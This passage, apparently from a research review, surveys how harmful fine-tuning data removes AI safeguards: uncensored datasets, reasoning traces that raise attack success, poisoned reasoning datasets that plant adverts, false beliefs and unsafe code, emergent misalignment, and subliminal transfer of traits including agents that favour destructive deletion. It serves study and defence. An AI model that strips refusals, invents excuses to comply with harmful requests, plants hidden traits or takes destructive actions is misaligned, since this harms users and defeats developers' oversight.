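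Other estimates of the lag vary with the tests used. Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months for early 2026 on its general index of model ability. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the private results are probably more reliable. Raschka's estimate of three months may therefore somewhat understate how far open-weight models lag.

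CAISI's comparison falls between these figures. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of four months. Because the gap was smaller in cybersecurity than overall, it isn't clear that open-weight models are especially weak in that field.

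Open-weight models can do serious harm even with a lag of several months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes a test from October 2026 in which GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases. Developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users.

All these estimates compare the best models of each kind, and the typical uncensored model is much smaller. But according to a July 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, people have also removed the safeguards from large models, sometimes within days of release, and researchers have demonstrated targeted removal on Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Removal at that scale is harder and can damage the model. At the time, there was no public evidence on whether it would work on the newest large models. If it does, the best uncensored model may trail the best closed model by little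 more than the best open-weight model does.

### Who wrote the standard harmful datasets

Someone who wants harmful training data may not need a model to generate it, because others have already published datasets. Lin and colleagues identified 559 uncensored datasets on Hugging Face. Of these, 398 contained harmful material, and the other 161 were datasets with refusals and other safety-related content removed. 10a Labs counted only 178 malicious datasets, probably in part because it used a narrower definition.

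Safety researchers tend to reuse a few well-known public datasets. These include harmful answers because many safety methods need them. A filter learns to recognise harmful text from examples of it. Training on human preferences often compares two answers to the same request, so one of the two must be harmful for the model to learn that harmful answers are worse.

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), from a team at Peking University, contains over 330,000 question-answer pairs that people labelled safe or unsafe. The answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small model that Stanford researchers made by fine-tuning Meta's first Llama to follow instructions. The researchers acknowledged that it lacked adequate safety measures. The Peking team's successor dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), used three Alpaca-style models based on successive versions of Llama. It contains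 265,000 labelled pairs, and the labels also include the severity of the harm.

The LLM-LAT harmful dataset comes from *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2024). Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's internal activity to push it towards a harmful answer, while training it to refuse anyway. Each request therefore needs both a harmful answer and a refusal. Zephyr-7B-Beta, a model from Hugging Face's researchers, wrote the harmful answers, and Llama 2 wrote the refusals. Lin and colleagues list the same model, Zephyr-7B-Beta, among the ten most downloaded uncensored models, with 6.9 million downloads.

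Dombrowski and colleagues made two harmful datasets for their Safety Gap Toolkit. One is the set of 51 training pairs they used to remove safeguards, and they don't state who or what wrote the answers. The other contains 1,111 test questions about biological, chemical and cyber attacks. A DeepSeek model wrote these questions, and the researchers published them without answers to avoid spreading dangerous information.

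| Dataset | Who wrote the harmful text | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Alpaca-7B (answers) | Safety filters and safety training |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Three Alpaca-style models (answers) | Safety training |
| LLM-LAT harmful dataset | Zephyr-7B-Beta (answers) | Making models harder to attack |
| Safety Gap Toolkit, training set | Not stated | Measuring the effect of removing safeguards |
| Safety Gap Toolkit, test set | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (questions only) | Testing compliance |

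None of these datasets includes reasoning traces, which newer collections add. Small models, with seven or eight billion parameters, wrote the answers in the first three. Their makers had trained them to follow instructions but had given them little safety training, so nobody had to remove their refusals. Small, permissive models have therefore been writing harmful data for years, mostly for researchers who wanted to make other models safer.

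Datasets of safe answers can also weaken a model's safeguards, so a count of harmful datasets leaves out some of the data that can do this. Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF after filtering out every unsafe answer. Many of the remaining answers were refusals. Compliance with dangerous biology requests still rose from almost zero to 86%, compared with 73% after training on the 51 harmful pairs. The safe dataset was much larger, and the model trained on it for 62 steps instead of eight, so this doesn't show that safe answers are more damaging than harmful ones.

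## Do reasoning traces make harmful data more damaging?

The best-known harmful datasets contain only bare answers, but datasets for reasoning models can also include reasoning traces. In a direct comparison on one small model, adding traces to the same harmful answers raised the attack success rate from 54% to 61%. The traces also prevented much of the damage that bare answers did to the model's other abilities. But harmful data can work very well without traces, and harmless reasoning data can also weaken refusals.

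### What a trace teaches

Without a trace, a harmful example shows the target a request and an answer that complies. With one, it also shows the steps in between: weighing the request, settling on helping and planning the answer. If $z$ is the trace, training on the example reduces this quantity:

$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_{<t}) \;-\; \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t})$$

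The first sum makes the target model more likely to produce the supplied reasoning, and the second makes it more likely to give the answer after that reasoning. The target therefore learns how to reason toward compliance as well as what a compliant answer looks like.

Reasoning traces could make harmful data more damaging because a reasoning model can change course before it answers. *The dark deep side of DeepSeek* describes how a small DeepSeek model handled harmful requests before any attack. It often recognised the harm in its first few steps. When it did start working on a request, it usually raised safety concerns later in the trace and then refused. A trace that continues to a harmful answer trains the model not to stop and refuse partway through, while an answer without a trace contains no example of this.

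Bare answers can also teach a reasoning model to stop reasoning, because they train it to go straight from request to answer. This can also affect how it handles requests that have nothing to do with harm. *Stealth Fine-Tuning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a Qwen model, after training on harmful data, answered a question from a standard benchmark without any reasoning.

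Harmless data without traces can do similar damage. In *SAFEPATH*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained two small DeepSeek reasoning models to refuse harmful requests without reasoning first. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, fell from 46.7% to 26.7%, but only to 43.3% when the training examples included safe reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 53.3% to 36.7% with either kind of data, so including traces doesn't always protect a model's reasoning.

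### The comparison on Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking

Yu and colleagues ran their main test on Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model from Alibaba with four billion parameters that handles images as well as text. Before training, it complied with none of 520 harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned it on three datasets:

- 145 harmful pairs from a public uncensored dataset
- the same pairs with reasoning traces added
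- 499 examples with traces derived from the target itself

DeepSeek-R1, a much larger open-weight reasoning model, helped produce the traces for both datasets that had them.

| Training data | Attack success rate | MathVista | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 61.13 | 56.09 | 71.24 |
| Harmful answers alone | 54.25% | 45.01 | 49.92 | 70.02 |
| The same answers with traces | 61.03% | 54.01 | 53.60 | 69.92 |
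| Traces derived from the target | 65.19% | 60.54 | 56.82 | 72.63 |

The three columns on the right give percentage scores on tests with harmless questions. MathVista contains mathematics problems with images, MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

Adding traces to the same answers raised the attack success rate by about seven points. It also recovered nine of the 16 points that the model had lost on MathVista. The answers alone had done little damage to its GSM8K score. GPT-5-Pro, the judge, rated the harmful replies only slightly more harmful with traces (3.46 out of 5) than without them (3.42).

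The dataset with target-derived traces gave the best results for an attacker, but it also had over three times as many examples as the others and used different requests, and the researchers gave some examples more weight than others in training. Any of these differences could account for the last four points of attack success. Training on its own reasoning may also disturb the model less because the text is familiar, but this comparison doesn't isolate that effect.

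Yu and colleagues also trained the model on their 499 examples with the traces removed, which is a better test of what the traces do. Accuracy on 100 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro fell from 84% to 41% without the traces, but only to 79% when the traces were left in and every example was weighted equally. The attack success rate was 42.3% without traces and 50.2% with them, a difference of about eight points, close to the seven-point gap in the main comparison.

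(For the full method, with its unequal weights, the paper lists 65.2% accuracy and 89.0% attack success. These two numbers are probably in each other's places. The first matches the attack success rate reported elsewhere in the paper, and nobody can score 65.2% on 100 questions.)

The loss of mathematical ability is too large to be due to chance. The gain in attack success is less certain because the paper gives one figure per dataset, and a different random seed alone could produce a gap of seven or eight points. Both comparisons point in the same direction, though, which is some evidence that the gain is real.

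The researchers tried their full method on two other models that reason about images. Attack success was 63.7% on GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, compared with 45.6% after training on harmful answers alone. On LLaVA-CoT, the figures were 85.6% and 65.2%. The method works on more than one model, but these tests didn't compare the same answers with and without traces, so they don't show how much the traces contributed. Results from a model with four billion parameters also don't show what would happen to one a hundred times larger.

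If the result holds more widely, the preserved ability may matter more than the extra compliance, because a damaged model is less useful to an attacker and easier to notice. A company that tests customers' fine-tuned models would probably notice a 16-point fall on MathVista, but not the fall of less than one point that followed training on target-derived traces.

### Bare answers can still be enough

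In *The dark deep side of DeepSeek*, a DeepSeek model's attack success rate rose from 2% to 96% after training on harmful answers without reasoning traces. University of Bristol researchers trained it for 40 steps, a single pass through 240 pairs from the LLM-LAT harmful dataset.

After this training, the model still wrote traces, but safety concerns rarely came up in them, and when one did, later steps usually overrode it. In some traces, the model took on a professional role, such as a biomedical researcher or a cybersecurity expert, and reasoned as that expert would. The training changed how the model reasoned even though the data contained only answers.

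This is hard to reconcile with the 54% that Yu and colleagues got from bare answers, but the two experiments used different models, requests and judges. The DeepSeek model may also have had weaker safeguards before training. The Bristol team measured 2% attack success for the unmodified model on 100 requests, but Jeung and colleagues recorded a harmfulness score of 37.3% for the same model on StrongReject, a standard test.

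The Bristol result is also weak evidence that reasoning models are easier to attack than others. The comparison model, Mistral-7B, reached only 78%, largely because it misunderstood some requests and gave irrelevant replies. The researchers say they removed outputs in which the reasoning model had misunderstood the question. If they kept Mistral's irrelevant replies, as their explanation implies, the two rates aren't comparable. They describe their findings as preliminary, and they didn't test whether the training had made the model worse at mathematics.

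### Collections of harmful traces

Researchers who build defences for reasoning models need examples of harmful reasoning, just as those who worked on earlier models needed harmful answers. Jeung and colleagues created the HarmChain dataset for this purpose. They used two distilled DeepSeek models, with seven and eight billion parameters, to generate reasoning traces and answers for 10,000 harmful questions from BeaverTails, and kept the 3,724 examples that a classifier labelled harmful.

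The team used HarmChain to adapt three existing defences to reasoning models so that it could compare them with its own. One trains a copy of a model on harmful data, measures how the copy's parameters change, and subtracts that change from the original model. The first step is ordinary harmful fine-tuning, here with traces, but the defence uses the resulting model only to measure the change.

*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, is a dataset for studying how harmful reasoning develops. It contains 1,018 reasoning traces from an earlier dataset for training safety monitors, with a label for the role of each of their 56,931 sentences. People labelled 691 sentences, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled the full set for $22.38. Other researchers can use the labels to train detectors of harmful reasoning.

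Four open-weight models wrote the traces:

| Model | Traces | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 333 | 26,653 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 324 | 14,746 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 221 | 8,525 |
| QwQ-32B | 140 | 7,007 |

Some of the requests were jailbreak prompts and others were plainly worded. Kakkar and colleagues note that many of these models comply with harmful requests even when nobody has edited or retrained them.

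The labels give some idea of what a target would learn from such traces. Kakkar and colleagues divide harmful sentences into those that set a safety concern aside, those that justify helping, those that work out the harmful content, and those that suggest ways to hide it. Together, these made up 69% of the text, while sentences that resisted the request made up less than 9%.

Most traces contain less persuasion than this list might suggest. In about 70% of the traces that turned to harmful content, the researchers found that the five sentences before the first turn neither raised a safety concern nor explained one away. The model just started on the task. Training on these traces would mostly teach a target model to do the task, and only sometimes teach it an argument for doing so.

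### Harmless reasoning data

A model can learn to reason its way into complying with harmful requests without training on any harmful traces. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested reasoning models trained on subjects such as mathematics and code. On 313 harmful requests from StrongReject, attack success rates were below 5% before this training and between 60% and 95% after it. The models came from several families and ranged from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters.

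One cause of this is what Yong and Bach call "self-jailbreaking", in which the model invents a harmless explanation for a harmful request and uses it as a reason to help. In one case, when asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, the model supposed that the person might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, although nothing in the request suggested this. Such reasoning appeared in 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, depending on the model, so much of the harm had other causes.

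The models could still recognize harmful requests. When asked directly whether the StrongReject requests were unsafe, they answered correctly 95% to 99% of the time. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the trace included a statement that the request was harmful or illegal.

To test whether these invented excuses cause compliance, Yong and Bach paused a model when it wrote one and had it rewrite the sentence until the excuse was gone. Across 102 cases, they measured two patterns in the model's internal activity, one linked to compliance and the other to perceived harmfulness. The original sentences raised the compliance measure by 3.1 and lowered the harmfulness measure by 2.9, while the replacements changed them by only −0.2 and 0.1. This is good evidence that the excuses change the model's internal state, although the experiment doesn't show why mathematics training produces them.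 Yong and Bach also searched the public training data of one model, s1.1, for common phrases of this kind and found none.

Results from Jeung and colleagues fit this account. When they closed the reasoning section before the eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model could write anything in it, the model's StrongReject score dropped from 37.3% to 0.4%. The model could evidently still refuse, and its harmful replies depended on room to reason. The change also lowered its AIME 2024 score from 53.3% to 40.0%.

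A small amount of safety data prevented most of the damage. Yong and Bach retrained the seven-billion-parameter s1.1 model from its starting point, adding 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the usual 1,000 on science and mathematics. The retrained model refused over 95% of harmful requests and reasoned as well as before. About 37% of its safe responses still contained an invented excuse for complying, but the model refused anyway.

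*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, June 2026) found a similar loss of safety. The study compared reasoning models with matched ordinary ones and scored safety as the share of adversarial requests that failed to get a harmful answer. Distilled reasoning models scored 20%, compared with 80% for their ordinary counterparts.

The researchers suggest that the length of traces is part of the reason. They measure how far a reasoning model $P$ has drifted from the original model $Q$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which is zero when two models give every possible text the same probability. For a trace $z$ followed by an answer $y$, the drift has two parts:

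$$D(P_{z,y} \,\|\, Q_{z,y}) = D(P_z \,\|\, Q_z) + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\big[D(P_{y \mid z} \,\|\, Q_{y \mid z})\big]$$

The first part is drift in the reasoning, and the second is the average drift in the answer given that reasoning. Both add up token by token. If a model drifts by 0.1 per token, a 1,000-token trace adds 100 to the total and a 50-token answer adds 5. Training on long traces can therefore move a model far from its original behaviour even if the drift per token is small.

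The argument is sound, but the total is only an upper limit on how much the final answers drift, so a model could reason very differently and still refuse the same requests. Kini and colleagues didn't measure drift on harmful requests, and they describe the analysis as diagnostic rather than causal. It covers only models with 1.5 billion parameters.

The drift also made some models refuse more. Models trained directly on reasoning traces refused 83% of harmless questions about ethics, up from 0.5%, even though they produced more toxic text than the ordinary models (41.9% against 17.7% with a neutral instruction). Distilled models, which also learn from a teacher's traces, stayed much closer to the ordinary ones on toxicity, at 20.3%. Reasoning data seems to disrupt the boundary between answering and refusing in ways that depend on the data and the request.

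### Contaminated reasoning datasets

Many developers don't write their own reasoning data. *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenThoughts-114k, a popular public dataset, has about 76,000 downloads a month on Hugging Face. Checking such a dataset is slow because one trace can be thousands of tokens long and ordinary reasoning is full of detours and false starts.

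Chaudhari and colleagues changed ten of the 1,000 examples in a public dataset so that the reasoning traces for some chemistry problems promoted a fictional textbook. They left the questions and final answers correct. After training on the dataset, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters recommended the book in 79% of its answers about chemistry study materials and never did so on other subjects.

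The effect could also cross from one subject to another. Altered chemistry traces led the model to recommend a particular privacy service in 69% of its answers about online privacy. In a coding test with 200 altered examples among 20,000, the model imported an unverified software library in 98% of the relevant programs. False beliefs were harder to plant. One about chemistry appeared in 43% of answers, while one about online privacy, also planted through chemistry traces, appeared in 22%.

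A developer would have little reason to suspect the data, because the Qwen model also improved at reasoning. In the privacy test, its score on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 78.0% to 88.2%. Further training on clean data barely weakened the planted behaviour. The filters tested missed most of the altered traces unless they also discarded much of the clean data.

These experiments planted adverts, false ideas and unsafe code, but didn't test whether altered traces can remove refusals. Such a test would need a careful baseline, because the s1.1 models that Yong and Bach examined were trained on 1,000 uncontaminated reasoning examples and already complied with most harmful requests. Someone who wanted to weaken refusals through a public reasoning dataset might not need to contaminate it.

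*Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, September 2025) had found it much harder to change a model's answers through its traces. The researchers tried to make a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters switch to a different problem partway through its reasoning. They altered only the traces, as in *Thought-Transfer*, which shares several authors with this paper. With the largest amount of altered data, 63.75% of traces in the main test ended on the wrong problem, but only 14% of final answers did. On two sets of coding problems, the attack affected 8% to 9% of answers.

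Foerster and colleagues give two explanations. Sometimes the model noticed that the problems didn't match and corrected itself, although it explicitly discussed the mismatch in only 17 of 680 cases. More often, it followed the altered reasoning to the end of the trace and then answered the original question anyway. Every altered trace in the training data came before a correct answer, so the model had in effect learned to ignore that part of its reasoning.

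The two studies' results may differ because of what each tried to make the model do. Recommending a book doesn't contradict anything the model already knows about chemistry, but solving the wrong problem conflicts with both the question and the correct answers in the training data. The false ideas in *Thought-Transfer*, which also contradicted what the model knew, had success rates between those of the adverts and those of the switched problems.

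An openly harmful dataset has no such conflict, because the trace and the answer both comply with the request. The separation that protected the final answers in Foerster and colleagues' experiment would therefore do little against the kind of data that Yu and colleagues used. It matters more for covert contamination, where someone alters the reasoning but must keep the answers looking clean.

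## What does the target model learn from the data?

From a harmful dataset, the target mainly learns to comply with harmful requests. It gains little knowledge unless the generator's answers contain something it doesn't already know. Training on another model's text can also change how the target behaves when nobody has asked for anything harmful. For instance, it may become more deceptive or quicker to delete files. This can happen even when the text looks innocent, in which case the effect is usually much stronger if the generator and target share a base model.

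### Compliance, knowledge and disposition

The evidence is strongest that the target model learns to comply with requests it used to refuse. GPT-4 refused far less often after training on 340 answers from a weaker Llama model, while its scores on harmless tests hardly changed.

The target model can also learn knowledge from the data, if the data contains it. In Kaunismaa and colleagues' chemistry experiment, newer generators gave better results even though the target had no refusals to remove. The quality of the data matters because, as *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) points out, a vague or technically wrong answer about hacking is unlikely to lead to a successful attack.

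Training can change a model's dispositions without changing its knowledge. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), researchers trained Qwen models to contradict the models' own beliefs about either Brexit or the Cannabis Act. The training caused misalignment but did not change scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The model with false beliefs about Brexit complied with harmful requests more than its two comparison models, but the one with false beliefs about the Cannabis Act complied less.

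### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad answer can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the first demonstration, in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model's answers to questions unrelated to programming then included dangerous advice, suggestions to make money through violence, and arguments for eradicating humanity.

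According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), most of the broad misalignment disappeared when Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course. Since only the code's apparent purpose had changed, the model had probably picked up something about the kind of assistant that would write it.

The same paper traces the effect to a small set of patterns in a Qwen model's internal activity, which existed before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on narrow bad data, 27.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. When the researchers removed these patterns throughout training, the figure was 0.0%. When they added the patterns to the original model, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned, without any bad data. Fine-tuning seems to strengthen a character that the model could already imitate, which would explain why narrow data has such broad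 effects. The experiments cover only one model, with 14 billion parameters.

In a harmful dataset, the person asks for something harmful and gets it. The security-course result suggests that such data should teach malice less readily than data like the insecure code, in which an assistant quietly harms someone who wanted ordinary help. But compliance and malice are not entirely separate. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, found mild misalignment in a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o that the company used for internal evaluations. The model sometimes recommended suicide to users unprompted, and fine-tuning on harmless human-written data made this worse.

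Domingues and colleagues tried to separate misalignment from lost refusals and lost ability. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 narrow datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They left out test questions on the subject of the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

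Here $r$ is the share of answers that show the behaviour. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every answer became bad. If a model was deceptive in 50% of answers before training and 75% after, it scores 0.5. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the results were:

| Model | Misalignment score | Change in ability (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −6.3 |
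| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −1.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | 0.0 |

The two Gemma 3 models became more misaligned while refusing slightly more often, so lost refusals can't fully explain the misalignment. However, the refusal figures are averages and could hide larger changes on particular datasets. Ministral's high misalignment score may partly reflect its loss of ability. Training the models on good answers to the same questions produced almost no misalignment, which is good evidence that the bad answers caused the misalignment.

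Qwen3.8-27B may be less resistant than it looks. The researchers fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. Because the model has an unusual architecture, this left part of most layers untouched.

Emergent misalignment is also easy to reverse, at least in the cases researchers have tried. In OpenAI's study, training the model on a small number of correct answers suppressed the misalignment, even when those answers were on a different subject from the data that caused it.

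### Subliminal transfer

A model can also pass on a trait through text that never mentions it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too. Misalignment passed to students the same way. The version published in Nature in April 2026, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports that traits still passed after the researchers removed references to them. Nature Asia notes that the mechanism is unclear and that most of the traits studied were simple.

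In these experiments, the trait passed when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues have a theoretical explanation. Suppose that a small change to the parameters, $\Delta\theta_{\text{teacher}}$, gives the teacher its trait. If the student starts from the same parameters and takes a small training step on the teacher's outputs, its own change satisfies, under suitable conditions:

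$$\Delta\theta_{\text{student}} \cdot \Delta\theta_{\text{teacher}} \geq 0$$

So the student's training step never points away from the change that gave the teacher its trait. The change that made the teacher like owls also slightly altered the numbers it wrote. A student with the same starting parameters can match those numbers by changing in a similar way, which also makes it like owls. A model with different starting parameters would have other ways to match them.

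*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports part of this account. It attributes the transfer to a direction in the model's internal activity and finds that some components of that direction are specific to one model, which would weaken transfer to other models.

### Transfer between different base models

Newer experiments show that a shared base model is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small models whose pretraining they could compare closely. Teachers with a favourite animal wrote numbers, and students trained on them. The researchers counted how many students favoured the animal more than every comparison student whose teacher had no favourite:

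| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison | Median rise among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row except the last compares Pythia models, mostly with 160 million parameters. Transfer occurred more often than by chance in every condition, but it was far weaker between different models.

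Larger models show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen model trained on these sequences named the cat as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of answers, while a Llama model trained on them did so in only a few percent. The effect on the Llama model was small but real, since it had never named the cat in 1,000 answers before training.

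Traits seem to pass between model families more easily through ordinary language than through numbers. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that traits passed through natural-language data regardless of which model wrote it or trained on it. A sentence can carry many more associations that different models share than a string of numbers can. Most synthetic training data is ordinary language, so results from number sequences may understate how easily traits spread between companies' models.

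### When the teacher supplies probabilities

In May 2026, Askin and colleagues found that an aligned teacher model could reverse a student model's misalignment even while the student trained on unsafe text. A harmful dataset seems to have the opposite effect, but they used a different training method.

Instead of learning the supplied text itself, the student learns to match the probabilities that a teacher $\pi_T$ assigns to every possible next token. Training reduces this quantity:

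$$\sum_t D\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the previous section's measure of drift between two models. The text $y$ now only supplies the context in which the student copies the teacher's probabilities. Suppose an unsafe answer begins with "Sure". Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the probability of "Sure" towards 100%. An aligned teacher might give "Sure" a probability of 2% and the first word of a refusal 90%, and the student would move towards those probabilities even though the answer in the text begins with "Sure".

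Askin and colleagues also tested teachers with each other's text. One Qwen teacher gave bad answers as a medical tutor, and another wrote bad summaries about sport. A student of the medical teacher was misaligned in 52.8% of test answers when trained on that teacher's own text and 51.7% when trained on the sports teacher's text. A student of the sports teacher trained on the medical teacher's text was misaligned in 12.8%. The choice of teacher made a much larger difference here than the choice of text.

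This method offers little protection against a harmful dataset. A file of answers contains one token at each position and no probabilities, so a model trained on it in the ordinary way learns from the text as written. A developer could have an aligned model supply the probabilities, but would have to choose to train that way. Outsiders also often can't get full probabilities from closed models.

A student model can still pick up a teacher's misalignment from text alone. Askin and colleagues had misaligned Llama models answer harmless questions, removed any answers that looked misaligned, and trained students on the rest. The teachers' test answers were misaligned 83.3% of the time and the students' 57.6%, compared with 6.7% for the original model. Students trained on answers to mathematics problems were misaligned less often, at 25.6%, even though they had six times as many examples.

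### Can skill pass through unrelated text?

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a Qwen model to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer unrelated instructions. They removed examples that mentioned counting or spelling, leaving 11,000. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on these examples, and its accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. In a similar test with answers from the original model, accuracy didn't improve.

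The original model could already count letters, though badly, so this training may have strengthened an existing skill. To test a new skill, the researchers trained the teacher to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random parameters. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn this, and its predictions then explained 92% of the variation in the outputs. The predictions of a student trained only on the teacher's unrelated text explained none of it. When the student also had the teacher's probabilities, its predictions explained 38%, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula.

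Unrelated text may therefore strengthen a skill the target partly has, but this experiment provides no evidence that such text alone can teach it a new one. Teaching a target unfamiliar chemistry would probably still require answers that contain the chemistry. All of these tests used a teacher and student from the same base model.

### How much compliance passes through harmless answers

The most direct test for this subject comes from June 2026. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened the refusals of two models by altering their internal activity at several strengths. The weakened models answered harmless questions only, and fresh copies of the same models trained on the answers. The researchers then measured what fraction of the teacher's change reached the student:

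$$\tau = \frac{\text{student} - \text{control student}}{\text{weakened teacher} - \text{original teacher}}$$

Each term is an attack success rate on 100 harmful requests. The control student learned from the original teacher. A ratio of 0 means the student's rate did not rise, and 1 means it rose as much as the teacher's.

| Strength of change | Llama 2 teacher | Llama 2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student | Llama 2 ratio | Qwen2.5 ratio |
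|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% | – | – |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

A Qwen model complied with 60% of harmful requests after training only on answers to harmless ones. The Llama student learned almost none of its teacher's compliance until the teacher had almost entirely stopped refusing. König and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 has stronger safety training. At the greatest strength, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs were garbled, so the ratio of 0.25 is more reliable than 0.32.

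The experiment lacks an important comparison with teachers altered in random directions, so some of the effect could come from any disturbance of the teacher, whether or not it concerned refusals. It also didn't test transfer between model families.

Student models pick up more of a teacher model's traits when they train on more of its data. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (August 2026), Dong, Liu and colleagues told a teacher to be evil and trained students on number sequences it wrote. On 300 test questions, language-model judges rated 2.0% of the control student's answers unsafe. For students trained on the evil teacher's sequences, the share was 10.7% with 10,000 examples, 23.0% with 20,000 and 33.7% with 40,000. Human judges saw the same trend and rated 38.0% of answers unsafe at 40,000 examples.

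The students picked up the teacher's malice and gave unsafe opinions and advice, but they were about as likely as before to begin their replies to harmful requests with a refusal. This is the reverse of what an attacker with a harmful dataset wants.

In a separate test with animal and plant preferences, Dong and colleagues fixed the amount of training at 60,000 examples and changed only how many were unique. More unique examples gave stronger transfer, up to a point. A small trial run could therefore understate the risk of the full dataset.

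### Unsafe habits in agents

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by editing files or closing accounts. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama agent to favour deletion and had it write plans for tasks that didn't call for deleting anything. They discarded every plan that contained a deletion-related word or named a destructive tool, then trained a fresh copy of Llama on the rest. On 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the new copy chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

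Not all of this came from the teacher's preference for deletion. When a teacher was trained on random harmless tasks, its student still reached 16.4%, apparently because the student had learned to write short plans that acted at once. The fairest comparison is with a teacher trained on the same tasks in the same format, but with reversible actions. Its student reached 6.9%. The result varied a lot between training runs, from 8.8% to 59.8%.

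The habit remained when agents could investigate before acting and their actions took effect in a simulated environment. The student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of its attempts, compared with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for the student of the reversible-action teacher. Students mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to destroy anything. Neither keyword filtering nor a second model that reviewed the plans prevented the transfer, and the researchers couldn't establish how the habit was transferred.

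Dang and colleagues also trained a Qwen student on the Llama teacher's plans. After training, the student chose destructive actions first in 25.5% of trials, up from 16.2% before. One of its three runs fell well below the original rate, so this is weak evidence that the tendency can transfer between model families.

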